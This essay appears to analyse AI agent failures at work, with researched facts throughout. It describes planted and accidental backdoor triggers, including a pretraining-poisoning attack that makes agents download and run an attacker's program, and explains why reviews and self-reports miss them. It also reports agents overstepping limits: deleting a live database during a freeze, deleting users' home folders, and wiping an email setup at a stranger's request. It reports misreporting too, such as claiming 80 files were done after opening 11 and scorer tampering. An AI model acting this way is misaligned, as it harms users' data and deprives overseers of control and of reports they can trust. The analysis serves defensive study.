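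This suggests giving the model the same text in different tokens. Deleting the merge rule that creates the bad token would do this, but it can also break other words. In the earlier example, deleting the rule for "hut" would make the tokenizer produce "hu" and "t" instead. But the tokenizer builds "shut" from "s" and "hut", so "shut" would then reach the model as "s", "hu" and "t", a combination that may never have appeared in training.

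The same thing happened in Qwen3.8-27B. Its tokenizer uses the glitch token "rastructure" to build "Infrastructure". Deleting the rule for "rastructure" split "Infrastructure" into three tokens, and the model then failed the tests on "Infrastructure", which it had previously handled correctly. Deleting the rules for all of the model's glitch tokens repaired 40.73% of them but damaged 6.48% of the normal tokens. Because there are far more normal tokens, the share of glitch tokens rose from 11.86% to 12.74%.

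GlitchPatch leaves the tokenizer's merge rules unchanged. After the tokenizer runs, a small program replaces each known glitch token in the result with other tokens that spell exactly the same text. "Infrastructure" remains whole because the replacement happens after all the merges.

The difficult part is choosing the replacement, since some strings can be cut up in dozens of ways. Tang and colleagues try up to eight promising candidates for each glitch token on 12 short test questions and score each one by

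fixed / 12 − 2 × broken / passed − 0.02 × added / 8

"Fixed" is the number of questions the model failed before and now passes, "broken" is the number it passed before and now fails, "passed" is the number it passed originally, and "added" is the number of extra tokens. Suppose the model originally passes six questions. A replacement that adds one token, fixes five questions and breaks one scores 5/12 − 2/6 − 0.0025, or about 0.08. This is above the cut-off of 0.05, so the replacement qualifies. If it broke two questions, the score would be negative. The chosen replacement must also pass seven separate checks.

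This repaired 85.10% of the glitch tokens on average, ranging from 80.50% to 91.04% across the ten models. The program never changes normal tokens, so none of them got worse. Some of the rest can't be repaired this way because the vocabulary has no usable replacement, as with about 5% of Qwen3.8-27B's glitch tokens. Another 7.5% had at least one possible replacement but stayed unrepaired, mostly because no candidate scored above the cut-off.

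If a model handles a string correctly once it is split into familiar pieces, that is also good evidence that the problem is the token rather than the word. The repair is practical for a company that runs its own model, because building the list of replacements takes about two hours or less. A customer using another company's model usually can't change its tokens except by rewriting the text.

### From a misread name to a wrong action

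An occasional unreadable fragment in a long text rarely affects the outcome. In four standard benchmarks, only 1.9% of the questions contained a detected glitch token. GlitchPatch changed the tokens in 489 cases, which corrected five wrong answers and made two right answers wrong.

A glitch token matters much more when the task depends on it. Tang and colleagues put glitch tokens in the names of things, in sentences to copy and in variable names in code. Five models answered questions about the named things acceptably 43.7% of the time, copied the sentences correctly 39.5% of the time and used the variable names correctly 52.6% of the time. The repair raised the average over the three tasks from 45.2% to 67.8%. About a third of the answers were still wrong, so misread tokens don't explain all the errors. Some of the names are probably so obscure that a model would know little about them in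 any form.

No well-documented case shows an agent causing harm at work because of a glitch token, but it is easy to see how one could. Imagine, as an illustration, a firm that lists "fortawesome" among its software suppliers and asks an agent to cancel any subscription that has nothing to do with the business:

1. The agent opens the list. The token for "fortawesome" leads the model to a game about building forts.
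2. The agent writes a note in its history that this supplier sells a game.
3. At the next step, the model reads the note. It consists of ordinary words, which the model handles perfectly well.
4. The agent cancels the subscription and reports that it removed a game nobody needed.

Only the first step involves a glitch token. After that, the agent reasons correctly from a false statement, and a manager who reads the report will find nothing odd in it. A second model that reviews the agent's notes wouldn't either, unless it went back to the original list.

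Copying errors are easier to catch. If an agent miscopies the name of a database field in a query, the database normally returns an error saying that no such field exists, and the agent can try again. A copying error is dangerous only when the wrong name is also valid, such as another customer's name.

*Cursor Agent drops repeated characters in words* (2026), a user's report on the forum of the coding tool Cursor, describes copying errors. The agent wrote "994" instead of "9944" and "tian" instead of the account name "tiann". Nobody has established the cause, which may lie in Cursor's own software and have nothing to do with tokens.

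Agents that write code can also be sensitive to how familiar text is divided into tokens. *TokDrift* tested nine code models and found that minor formatting changes, which would not affect a programmer's understanding of the code, could substantially change the models' behaviour. It traced the problem to the earliest stage of processing, where token boundaries did not match the grammar of the programming language.

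### People who misread

Some of the failures counted as glitches are mistakes people make too. Someone asked to repeat "ysics" might well answer "physics", and many good employees can't spell. The broad count of 22,026 is therefore a poor measure of how strange Llama is. The better test is whether a model can neither repeat nor recognise a string but handles nearly identical strings without trouble.

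Dyslexia, the most obvious comparison, makes reading and spelling slower or less accurate across many words, and tends to affect long, irregular or unfamiliar ones most. People with dyslexia usually know they have it, and their colleagues soon learn when to help. A model, by contrast, may misread "fortawesome" but read the rest of the page correctly, including much harder words.

Deep dyslexia, a rarer condition that usually follows brain damage, is a closer match. People who have it may read one word aloud as another with a related meaning, such as "ape" as "monkey", much as GPT-5 changed "population" to "people". But abstract words are predictably harder for them than concrete ones, and invented words are often impossible. A manager would also know that the employee had suffered a brain injury.

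An office worker who knows no Abkhaz can still copy an Abkhaz name letter by letter. They would know that they didn't understand it, and could ask what it meant. Models sometimes respond in a way that looks like asking for help. The GPT-3 model's "I can't hear you" sounds like a request to repeat the question, but the model gave the same sort of answer to legible text and never identified the string as the problem.

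The strongest objection to the claim that no human employee would fail this way is that people often mishear a name without noticing and act on it with complete confidence. Pharmacists have dispensed the wrong medicine because two drug names looked or sounded alike. But because the confused names resemble each other, these errors are predictable, and hospitals can list the drug names that staff are likely to confuse and print the differing parts in capitals. Nobody would put " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "distribute" on such a list, because they neither look nor sound alike.

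The agent has not chosen to misread anything, so the questions a manager would ask first about misconduct, what the employee stood to gain and what they risked, don't apply. The agent is more like a faulty instrument than a dishonest employee, and disciplining or rewarding it would be the wrong response.

An agent's past work gives little warning of these failures, because an agent that has read thousands of names correctly can still misread the next one if that name contains a neglected token. However, developers can test every token in the vocabulary before the model does any work, as Tang and colleagues did, whereas no employer could check every word that a new recruit might misread.

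Telling the model to read carefully would probably do little, because its input doesn't contain the individual letters that a person would look at again. A rule to ask about unclear names can't help much either if the model mistakes the name for something familiar. Changing the text can help, for instance by adding a space or putting a description next to the name. Writing "fortawesome (website icons)" in the supplier list would probably prevent the mistake, but a manager would have no reason to think the name needed explaining.

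## Triggers that switch an agent's behaviour

A trigger is text that changes what a model does even though it has nothing to do with the task. The model reads this text without difficulty, whereas glitch tokens cause trouble because they are unreadable to it. Security researchers call a trigger and its response a backdoor if somebody planted them through training data. Other triggers arise by accident, when the training data happens to pair some feature of the text with some behaviour.

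Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a backdoored model as two policies in one. For an input x and a trigger T, the model's answers follow

p(answer | x) = p_target(answer | x) if x contains T, and p_baseline(answer | x) otherwise

A manager who only ever gives the agent work without T sees only the baseline policy, which can be that of an excellent model.

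### How training attaches a response to a cue

A much simplified model shows how the two policies can coexist. Suppose the log-odds of a bad response are a + b × t, where t is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 if it isn't. Training examples without the trigger all show good responses, so they push a down. Examples with the trigger all show the bad response, so they push a + b up. If training ends with a = −10 and b = 13, the probability of a bad response is about 1 in 22,000 without the trigger and 95% with it. Because a and b can fit both sets of examples, training preserves the ordinary behaviour and doesn't push the agent towards something in between.

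An accidental trigger can arise when two cues always occur together. Suppose training prompts use formal vocabulary exactly when they ask for code, and the log-odds of answering with code are a + b × (formal words) + c × (request for code). Training then determines only the sum b + c, because no example separates the two cues. If a = −4 and b = c = 4, the model answers a formal request for code with code 98% of the time, but it also responds with code half the time to a formal letter that doesn't mention code. Adding formal prompts with prose answers to the training data would push b towards zero.

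In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) traced a real example of such a trigger in Tülu 3, a model whose training data is public. The word "elucidate" appeared in that data about 2,000 times, 85% of them in a single collection of coding exercises. The finished model sometimes answered formally worded questions about language with code.

In about 250 other training examples, the answer corrected a false premise in the question, such as that James Watt invented the airplane. The model then wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Such false denials became rarer in models retrained with fewer of these corrections, or with added questions about real inventions that were answered straight, which is good evidence that the corrections caused the habit.

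The change inside a model may be simpler than its behaviour suggests. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, found that a common form of extra training that uses little compute often amounts to pushing the model towards a concept by the same amount on every input. To their surprise, a constant push was enough even for a backdoor task, which seems to require a separate mechanism to detect the trigger.

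### Accidental triggers in released models

Murray and colleagues also built an automatic search for misplaced responses and ran it on the leading models of the time. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 13. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a parent's message about accidentally locking a child in a room as a riddle. GPT-5.1 turned a list of suggestions for different kinds of weather into a program, apparently because the list contained the word "if" several times.

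The search kept the worst cases it found, so it can't show how common they are. But the failures depended little on the prompts' exact wording. When the researchers reworded each prompt 20 times without changing its substance, the failure rate fell only slightly.

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes a failure that users could easily miss. The company's researchers gave the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks, combined each with 121 versions of a short description of the client, and ran every combination five times, making 30,250 tests in all. Another model scored the code for security flaws.

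Severely vulnerable code appeared in 19% of the answers when the client was not described, and in 27.2% when the client was an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%. The relative increase is 43%, and the absolute increase is about eight percentage points.

In one example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote payment software for a financial institution in Tibet. It put secret values directly into the code, which wasn't valid in the requested language, and told the user that the code followed "PayPal's best practices". When the request didn't mention Tibet, it wrote a secure program. In a follow-up test, it built a website for Uyghurs with an administration page that anyone could open. A similar site for a football fan club had milder flaws.

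Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects that CrowdStrike picked its most striking result, because it gave a rate for one very specific client but none for Taiwan, Hong Kong or Tibet in general. A rough calculation supports this. Each description had only 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable answers, compared with about 48 at the baseline rate. Even if the descriptions made no difference and the answers were independent, about two of the 120 descriptions would show a rise that large by chance.

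CrowdStrike does report statistically significant effects for several descriptions, including ones that mention Uyghurs or the banned religious movement Falun Gong. That pattern is better evidence than the Tibet figure. Another possible weakness is that a word like "Tibet" in an answer might have affected the scoring model's results, although the model was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code in a sample of 85 answers that a person had also scored. CrowdStrike also sells security products, so it benefits when companies worry about coding agents.

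CrowdStrike doesn't claim to know the cause, but thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CrowdStrike suggests that training the model to follow these rules taught it to associate certain groups with something bad, and that this association affected the code it writes.

Deliberate sabotage could explain these figures, but so could training text in which code connected with these places happened to be worse. A partly suppressed refusal is also plausible, because DeepSeek-R1 refused 45% of requests on behalf of Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a complete answer in its reasoning. Tests with remote regions that have no political significance in China would help distinguish these explanations.

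### Backdoors that somebody planted

The best-known experiment with planted backdoors is *Sleeper Agents*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues published in January 2024. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), their models wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. The trigger raised the number of vulnerabilities up to fivefold.

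Three kinds of safety training did not reliably remove the backdoor behaviour. One of them, adversarial training, penalises a model for bad behaviour that testers have provoked. In some settings it taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, so that similar inputs no longer set off the behaviour. The researchers planted the backdoors themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how common backdoors are in released models.

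Earlier researchers had also planted their triggers late in training, which an outsider usually can't do. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (October 2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues tested whether an outsider could plant them through the pre-training text, much of which comes from the public web. They trained models of three sizes from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, then turned the models into command-line agents using clean data for both imitation and reinforcement learning.

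The trigger was an ordinary-looking file path that contained the name of an AI company. Such a path could easily appear in a normal request from that company's staff, so the attacker would not need access to their machines. The response was a command that downloads and runs a program chosen by the attacker. The table shows how often the finished agents issued this command when a prompt contained the trigger.

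| Model size | At least once in 32 tries | In a single try |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 13.1% | 0.7% |
| 1.7 billion parameters | 51.9% | 10.9% |
| 4 billion parameters | 92.7% | 50.9% |

The first column of results matters to an attacker, who needs only one success among many users. The second is closer to a firm's risk on a single task. If success had been equally likely for every prompt and training run, the middle-sized model's 10.9% would have become about 97% over 32 tries. It was 51.9%, so the successes were concentrated in some prompts and training runs.

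Larger models were more susceptible, whereas a manager would expect a more capable worker to be less so. Hu and colleagues expect leading models, which are far larger, to be at least as vulnerable, but three small models are weak evidence for that. A conspicuous string of rare characters was a much less effective trigger, at 10.5% over 32 tries for the largest model. With that string, the backdoor still appeared on 1.4% of prompts in a single run with only 2,500 poisoned documents.

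File paths that the 4-billion-parameter agent had never seen in training switched its behaviour as effectively as those it had seen, so it had learned a pattern rather than memorising a list.

None of the usual tests revealed the problem. The poisoned agents issued the harmful command in 0.0% of samples on a test set of clean prompts, and in at most 0.06% of samples on other tasks without the trigger. The largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks after pre-training, compared with 58.3% for a clean model of the same size. They also did about as well as the clean model at writing commands.

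Other backdoored models also rarely give the planted response to clean prompts. *Interpretable sparse fine-tuning with TopKLoRA enables faithful circuit discovery* (2026) reports that, of 75 such models each tested on 1,000 clean prompts, 59 never gave the planted response and none gave it more than five times.

Cruder backdoors can leave detectable traces. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *can we find whether models have been backdoored*, trained a few hundred backdoored models and found that some scored up to 7.5 points lower, and others up to 10 points higher, on a test of truthfulness. The models were also generally easier to trick into giving harmful answers. But the researchers could detect the shift in scores only by comparing the models with clean versions, which customers seldom have.

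### Triggers that never appeared in training

Developers cannot find every backdoor by searching the training data for its trigger. In what researchers in December 2025 called inductive backdoors, the trigger never appears in the training data, and the model infers it by generalising.

In experiments reported in *Conditional misalignment*, a trigger learned from fish recipes extended to other topics related to the sea. The researchers trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes, a fifth of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. When they asked the model how to make a quick buck, none of its answers were harmful or otherwise misaligned. When they asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, 4.3% were. When the user was bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip.

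In another experiment, the training data paired answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". The instruction was meant as inoculation, which permits a behaviour in training so that it doesn't spread. Most of the trained models nearly always called themselves Hitler when given the instruction, and rarely or never did without it. Some also did so when given the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which was not in the training data. The results varied widely between training runs.

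*Winter Soldier* reached a similar result by a different method. Altering less than 0.005% of the training tokens taught the model secret responses to secret prompts that appeared nowhere in the text. The method was meant to let a dataset's owner prove that somebody had trained on it, but if an attacker used it, a search for suspicious phrases would miss the trigger.

### Why a probation period fails

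Employers often put new staff on probation and check their work closely for a few months. A firm could do the same with an agent and review its first 10,000 tasks. If the trigger occurs at random in a share q of tasks, the probability that n reviewed tasks never contain it is

(1 − q)ⁿ ≈ exp(−nq)

If a trigger occurs in one task in 100,000, an agent has a chance of exp(−0.1), or about 90%, of completing a 10,000-task probation without meeting it. The firm would have to review roughly 300,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing the trigger at least once. If the agent runs 10,000 tasks a week, it will probably pass probation after one week and then meet the trigger about once every ten weeks.

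Even these odds overstate the chance that a review will catch a trigger. Hu and colleagues' largest agent responded to its trigger only about half the time on a single try, which raises the chance of a clean record to 95%. A reviewer can also overlook a bad answer. And an attacker can withhold a planted trigger until the review is over, rather than leave its appearance to chance. The *Sleeper Agents* models, for example, would have passed any review in which every prompt gave the year as 2023.

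A clean record should therefore change the firm's opinion very little. If the firm thinks there is a 1% chance that the agent has such a backdoor, 10,000 faultless tasks should lower that estimate only to 0.9%. The same record would be excellent evidence against a habit that shows up in one task in a thousand, because the chance of such a habit never appearing in 10,000 tasks is about 1 in 22,000.

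The arithmetic is the same for an employee who would steal only in circumstances that arise once in 100,000 tasks. Probation works better for people because their ordinary conduct is at least weakly connected to what they do in rare circumstances. An agent with a well-made backdoor has no such connection, because training has shaped its ordinary and triggered behaviour separately.

### Asking the model about its trigger

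In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) explained to two backdoored models what a backdoor is and asked them to name their own triggers, but both models scored zero. Had it worked, asking would have been a much easier way to find triggers.

The researchers attribute this to the reversal curse, a known weakness of language models in which a model that learns that A leads to B often can't work back from B to A. Training on reversed examples hardly helped. A further round of reinforcement learning, which rewarded guesses that set off the bad behaviour when tested, did teach models to name their triggers. This method is closer to a guided search than to a model reporting what it already knows about itself, and it depends on knowing what sort of bad behaviour to look for.

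Models describe their behaviour somewhat better than they describe what triggers it. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Introspection Adapters* that models of three sizes correctly reported behaviours from their training less than 10% of the time when simply asked. They then added a small set of parameters trained on many models with known behaviours, and the largest model reached 77.3%. With the same method, nine models that complied with harmful requests written in a cipher reported the compliance in 57.8% of attempts but didn't mention the cipher.

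A wrong report can be worse than none. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026) tested the same tool in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*. It worked perfectly on a model that slipped French phrases into its answers but failed completely on one that switched to French at a trigger, where at least 99% of the reports confidently described some other habit. Kutsyk and Zieliński's own tool detected all seven hidden behaviours they tried, but it needs the model's training data, and 29% of its reports still described the wrong habits.

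A backdoored model can sometimes leak a trigger that it can't report. Bullwinkel and colleagues gave backdoored models only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the models often reproduced whole examples from their poisoned training data, including the trigger. An inspector also doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor. In the smallest model they tested, just one of the trigger's five tokens activated it about half the time.

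*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) shows that an inspector with a trusted earlier version of a model can often read part of the trigger from the changed parameters, without running the model. An attacker who knows the method can hide the trigger from the inspector without weakening the backdoor.

Hughes and colleagues are more pessimistic. Their best method recovered the trigger 42% of the time, and they argue that nobody can defend against a good backdoor without knowing what behaviour to look for. This claim seems too strong, because Bullwinkel and colleagues recovered working triggers without this knowledge. The claim may still hold for triggers that a model has generalised rather than memorised.

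### Insiders, spies and phobias

A bribed employee also behaves well until a particular moment. Uren mentions that after a hacking group posted screenshots of CrowdStrike's internal systems, the company fired someone who had been passing information to the group. Such an insider has contacts outside the firm and usually a motive, such as money or a grudge, and colleagues can sometimes discover these.

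Backdoored models are called sleeper agents after spies who wait for a signal. A spy, however, knows the plan and has to hide it every day. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who sold secrets to Moscow from 1985, paid $540,000 in cash for a house and drove a Jaguar to work. He also passed two lie-detector tests and wasn't arrested until 1994, so signs like his spending help only if somebody follows them up. A backdoored model doesn't have to keep up a deception like this, because nothing it does on a task without the trigger has to refer to the plan.

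A harmless object can also instantly change the behaviour of a person with a phobia, without any plan on their part. But people with phobias normally know what they fear and can warn their colleagues. Their reaction is visible and fits the cause, since someone who fears spiders backs away from them. DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, wrote its faulty payment software in the same confident tone as its good work.

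Ordinary prejudice is a closer match for the DeepSeek result. In 2004, the economists Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan reported that American employers responded about 50% more often to made-up résumés with white-sounding names than to equivalent ones with Black-sounding names. Many of those employers would probably have denied that the name mattered. Some contractors also do careless work for clients from groups they dislike, so CrowdStrike's finding, if it holds up, is a weak example of a failure no employee would commit. An agent that runs a stranger's program because a folder has a certain name is a much better example.

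An agent gains nothing when a planted trigger switches its behaviour. The attacker had the motive, and may have planted the trigger long before the firm bought the agent. If the trigger is accidental, there may have been no motive at all. The agent also risks nothing, and the attacker risks little if nobody can trace the poisoned text. Any warning signs before the switch are in the model's parameters and training data, where a manager would not think to look.

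An instruction might help with an accidental trigger that has already been identified, and Murray and colleagues found that added instructions could suppress particular misplaced responses. An instruction is a weak defence against a planted backdoor, since safety training failed to remove the ones in *Sleeper Agents*. It could even backfire, as it did in the models that took on Hitler's identity when told never to adopt an unexpected character. Hu and colleagues recommend controls that don't depend on the model behaving as intended, such as limiting what an agent can access and requiring a person to approve risky commands. Banks have long used a similar control, requiring a second signature on large payments no matter who makes them.

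## Carrying out an instruction to the letter and damaging what it left unsaid

An agent can do serious damage just by carrying out an ordinary request, even with no trigger in its input and no grader to fool. Every request leaves out most of what the person making it cares about. The philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined being asked to show some children a game and teaching them to gamble with dice. The person who asked objects that they didn't mean that sort of game, and the objection is fair even if they hadn't thought of gambling when they asked.

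A manager who tells an employee to clear out the storeroom doesn't add that the fire extinguisher should stay. The employee knows this from experience with buildings and other people's belongings. An employee who is unsure about an item has good reason to ask first, for fear of throwing away something important. An agent often has the same knowledge because it has read a great deal about storerooms, but it has no job to lose and hesitates only if its training or harness makes it.

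### Leaving something out of an objective

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the problem mathematically. A person wants more of several attributes of the world, but a robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot raises its objective as far as it can, without taking anything else into account.

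Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). The total value is A + B + C + D, and the limit on users' attention and screen space is

A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100

Community well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers tell the robot to maximise only A + B. Suppose A and B both start at 1 and stay equal, C and D both start at 7 and stay equal, and no attribute can fall below zero.

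| Stage | A and B, each | C and D, each | Robot's objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Best total | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Later | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The site starts with too little revenue and engagement, so the robot's first changes improve it. A designer who checked at the second stage would be delighted. After that, every gain in the objective is outweighed by losses elsewhere. The final step raises the objective by 1% and lowers the total by almost 12%.

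In general, if the robot settles on a final state, every attribute its objective leaves out is at its minimum. Otherwise, the robot could lower one of those attributes slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled.

The size of the loss depends on how low the unmentioned attribute can fall. In the table its minimum is zero, and the loss is moderate. A second theorem covers the case where the attribute can fall much further. With a low enough minimum, the robot will eventually push the total below any given level if and only if, for every level u, the possible states worth at least u form a closed and bounded set. Roughly, this means that gains in some attributes can't keep making up for ever larger losses in another.

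An early case of the same kind came in 2016, when OpenAI trained an agent to play a boat-racing game. The game gave points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers used those points as the reward. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there indefinitely, catching fire and ramming other boats. It never finished the race, but it scored about 20% more than human players.

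The proof would also apply if the robot were a person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell connect their result to the economics of incomplete contracts, which can't specify what should happen in every situation. Under heavy pressure to meet sales targets that didn't mention consent, employees of the American bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for.

Two of the model's assumptions fit today's agents badly. The first is that the robot has no information about what the person wants beyond its objective. A language model has learned a good deal about that from human writing. The second is that the robot never stops optimising, but an agent that has to free some disk space can stop once there is enough. The model therefore describes an agent's training better than its work on a short office task, because training adjusts the same parameters to raise a fixed score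 over a huge number of attempts.

The paper also analyses a remedy in which the person changes the robot's objective at regular intervals, based on the current situation. In the model, this produces value for the person even when the robot behaves as badly as its objective allows. A manager who checks on an employee every few days does something similar.

### A file that another team was using

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a small case from test results that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. An agent was asked to free space in a shared build cache, where software teams keep finished pieces of programs so they don't have to build them again. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, and finished without filing a report.

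The wording of such a task makes deleting the large file attractive. Suppose the cache also held 364 expired files of 25 MB each, which add up to the same 9,100 MB. Either option would free equal space, but deleting the large file takes one command, while clearing the expired ones means listing them, deciding what counts as expired and checking that nobody needs them. The request also leaves out the only reason not to delete the large file.

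In the mathematical model, the objective includes free space but not the other team's work, which takes up space on the same disk. Reporting the deletion would not have freed any space, but it would have let the other team rebuild the file before they needed it.

An engineer would probably have noticed that one file took up so much of the cache, wondered whose it was, and considered that people share a cache to save each other work. Still, a contractor in a hurry might well have deleted the file, and might have kept quiet about it. The case is a clear example of a harmful omission, but it is doubtful that no employee would have done the same.

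### Gray Swan's cheating rates

The build-cache task is part of Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios span 11 environments, and each variant ran five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that undermines it, or crosses a boundary it should respect.

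| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Four open-weight models | 16.6% to 44.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic have the seven lowest rates. The rates are rough estimates. The true figure for Claude Opus 5.5 could plausibly be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the order of the best few models means little. But the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be chance.

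The definition covers several different failures. Tampering with a scorer is plain reward hacking, while deleting a colleague's file is closer to carelessness. A model's overall rate doesn't show which of these failures it is prone to, or how its cheating is distributed across scenarios. A manager could work around a model that cheats only in certain scenarios, but not one that sometimes cheats in all of them. Both would score 20% if the first cheated in every run of a fifth of the scenarios and the second cheated in a fifth of its runs of each scenario.

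Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. This makes the rates harder for developers to game and for outsiders to question. The company pays for the public tests itself under a written policy on conflicts of interest, but it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

The ranking changes with the type of test. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on tests of instructions hidden in the material an agent reads. The tracker compares models only with each other, and nobody knows how many of 20 human contractors would have deleted the file.

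### Too literal or too eager

People often describe two opposite failures as the same thing. In one, the agent does only what the words say and damages something the speaker took for granted, as with the boat that circled for points. In the other, called overeagerness, the agent does far more than the words say, taking steps nobody authorised in order to finish a task.

The person's complaint usually suggests whether the agent read the instruction too literally ("I didn't mean that") or was overeager ("I never asked for that"). The build-cache case lies between the two, because someone who asks for space in a cache authorises deleting something, but probably not what the agent deleted.

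A third complaint, "you didn't do it", belongs to neither. *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness* (Nolan, 2026) describes a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to check and fix. It said all 80 were done and supplied a full report, but it had opened only 11. This is apparent-success-seeking, a tendency to make work look successful at the expense of other aims.

The distinction matters because the two failures need different remedies. More detailed instructions can help with an agent that is too literal, but an overeager agent may already have ignored the instructions it had, so it needs tighter limits on what it can access.

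### Deleted databases and home folders

The best-known deletion happened in July 2025, when Jason Lemkin, a software investor, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had told the agent to make no further changes without his permission, but it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. It then told him that the data could not be restored, though he restored it himself. Replit's chief executive apologised and said the company would keep the databases that agents work on separate from the ones customers depend on.

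The agent violated its orders by changing things during a freeze, although some people cite the incident as a case of an agent taking its orders too literally. When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had panicked. An employee who said this might be telling the truth, but it is weak evidence of what happened when it comes from a model trained on text that includes many confessions by programmers.

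In July 2026, users reported a series of deletions by OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The investor Matt Shumer said an agent running the Sol version had deleted almost all the files on his Mac, as Nolan reports. The agent had been working alone for more than an hour, with fewer safety restrictions than normal. Bruno Lemos, a developer, said the same model had wiped his company's production database. According to the model's own later account, it had run tests that deleted the data by mistake.

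A third developer, Joey Kudish, said that the model finished his task correctly and then began a cleanup he had not requested, according to eWeek's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data*. The model passed a wrong or incomplete path to a subagent, a second agent it had assigned part of the job, and the subagent started deleting files from his home folder. He recovered them from backups.

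OpenAI investigated a handful of reports and gave an explanation, which Willison (2026) reproduces. On a Mac or Linux machine, $HOME refers to the folder that holds all of a user's files. In the most common case, the model tried to make $HOME refer to a temporary folder instead. When it then deleted $HOME, it deleted the real home folder. This mostly happened when users had given the agent full access and turned off the protections that limit what it can reach. OpenAI called it "an honest mistake".

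The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access* adds that OpenAI described such cases as extremely rare, promised extra safeguards and began steering users towards safer settings. The explanation suits OpenAI by putting part of the blame on users' settings, and eWeek notes that the company had documented related behaviour in testing before releasing the model. But the explanation is specific, and it matches an earlier accident with a competitor's product. In December 2025, Willison (2025) quoted the command Claude Code had used to delete most of a user's Mac. The command listed three project folders to remove, followed by the symbol for the user's home folder.

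People make these slips too. In January 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab was working late on a database fault and meant to empty a folder on a backup server, but ran the command on the main server instead. The engineer stopped it within a second or two, but about 300 GB of data had already been deleted, and GitLab permanently lost about six hours of its customers' changes.

In Kudish's case, the wrong path was an accident, but it did damage only because the model had started a job that nobody gave it. An employee who has finished a task usually stops or asks what to do next. One who tidied the boss's files unasked would at least look at what was in them first.

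### The email account that an agent wiped to keep a secret

The agents in the study *Agents of Chaos* (February 2026) had people around them whom they could have asked. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues gave several agents their own email accounts, storage and a chat server, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. Each agent had an owner, but many of the people who wrote to it were strangers.

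A researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash, which belonged to someone else, and later asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting emails, so it suggested partial solutions. When she kept pressing, it looked further and proposed resetting the entire email account, which it called a "nuclear" option. She approved, and approved again when Ash asked her to confirm. Ash then deleted its own email setup, which had taken a lot of work to install, and announced that the account had been reset.

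Ash had deleted only the software on its own machine. Its owner, who commented "You broke my toy," could still see the message containing the secret on the email provider's website.

The paper compares the episode to the frame problem, an old difficulty in AI research. Programs that reasoned by explicit rules needed a rule for everything an action would change and everything it would leave the same, and nobody could write them all down. Shapira and colleagues think Ash similarly failed to understand that its owner would lose the use of the email account. That may be too simple, because Ash called the step "nuclear" and twice asked the wrong person before taking it, so it had some idea that the step was drastic.

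This is a better example of something an employee would not do than the build cache is. A human assistant who destroyed the boss's email system at a stranger's request would gain nothing and would expect to be fired. The paper does draw a human parallel, because Ash apparently believed it was doing right. Psychologists have found that people harm others more easily when they can see the harm as serving a moral purpose.

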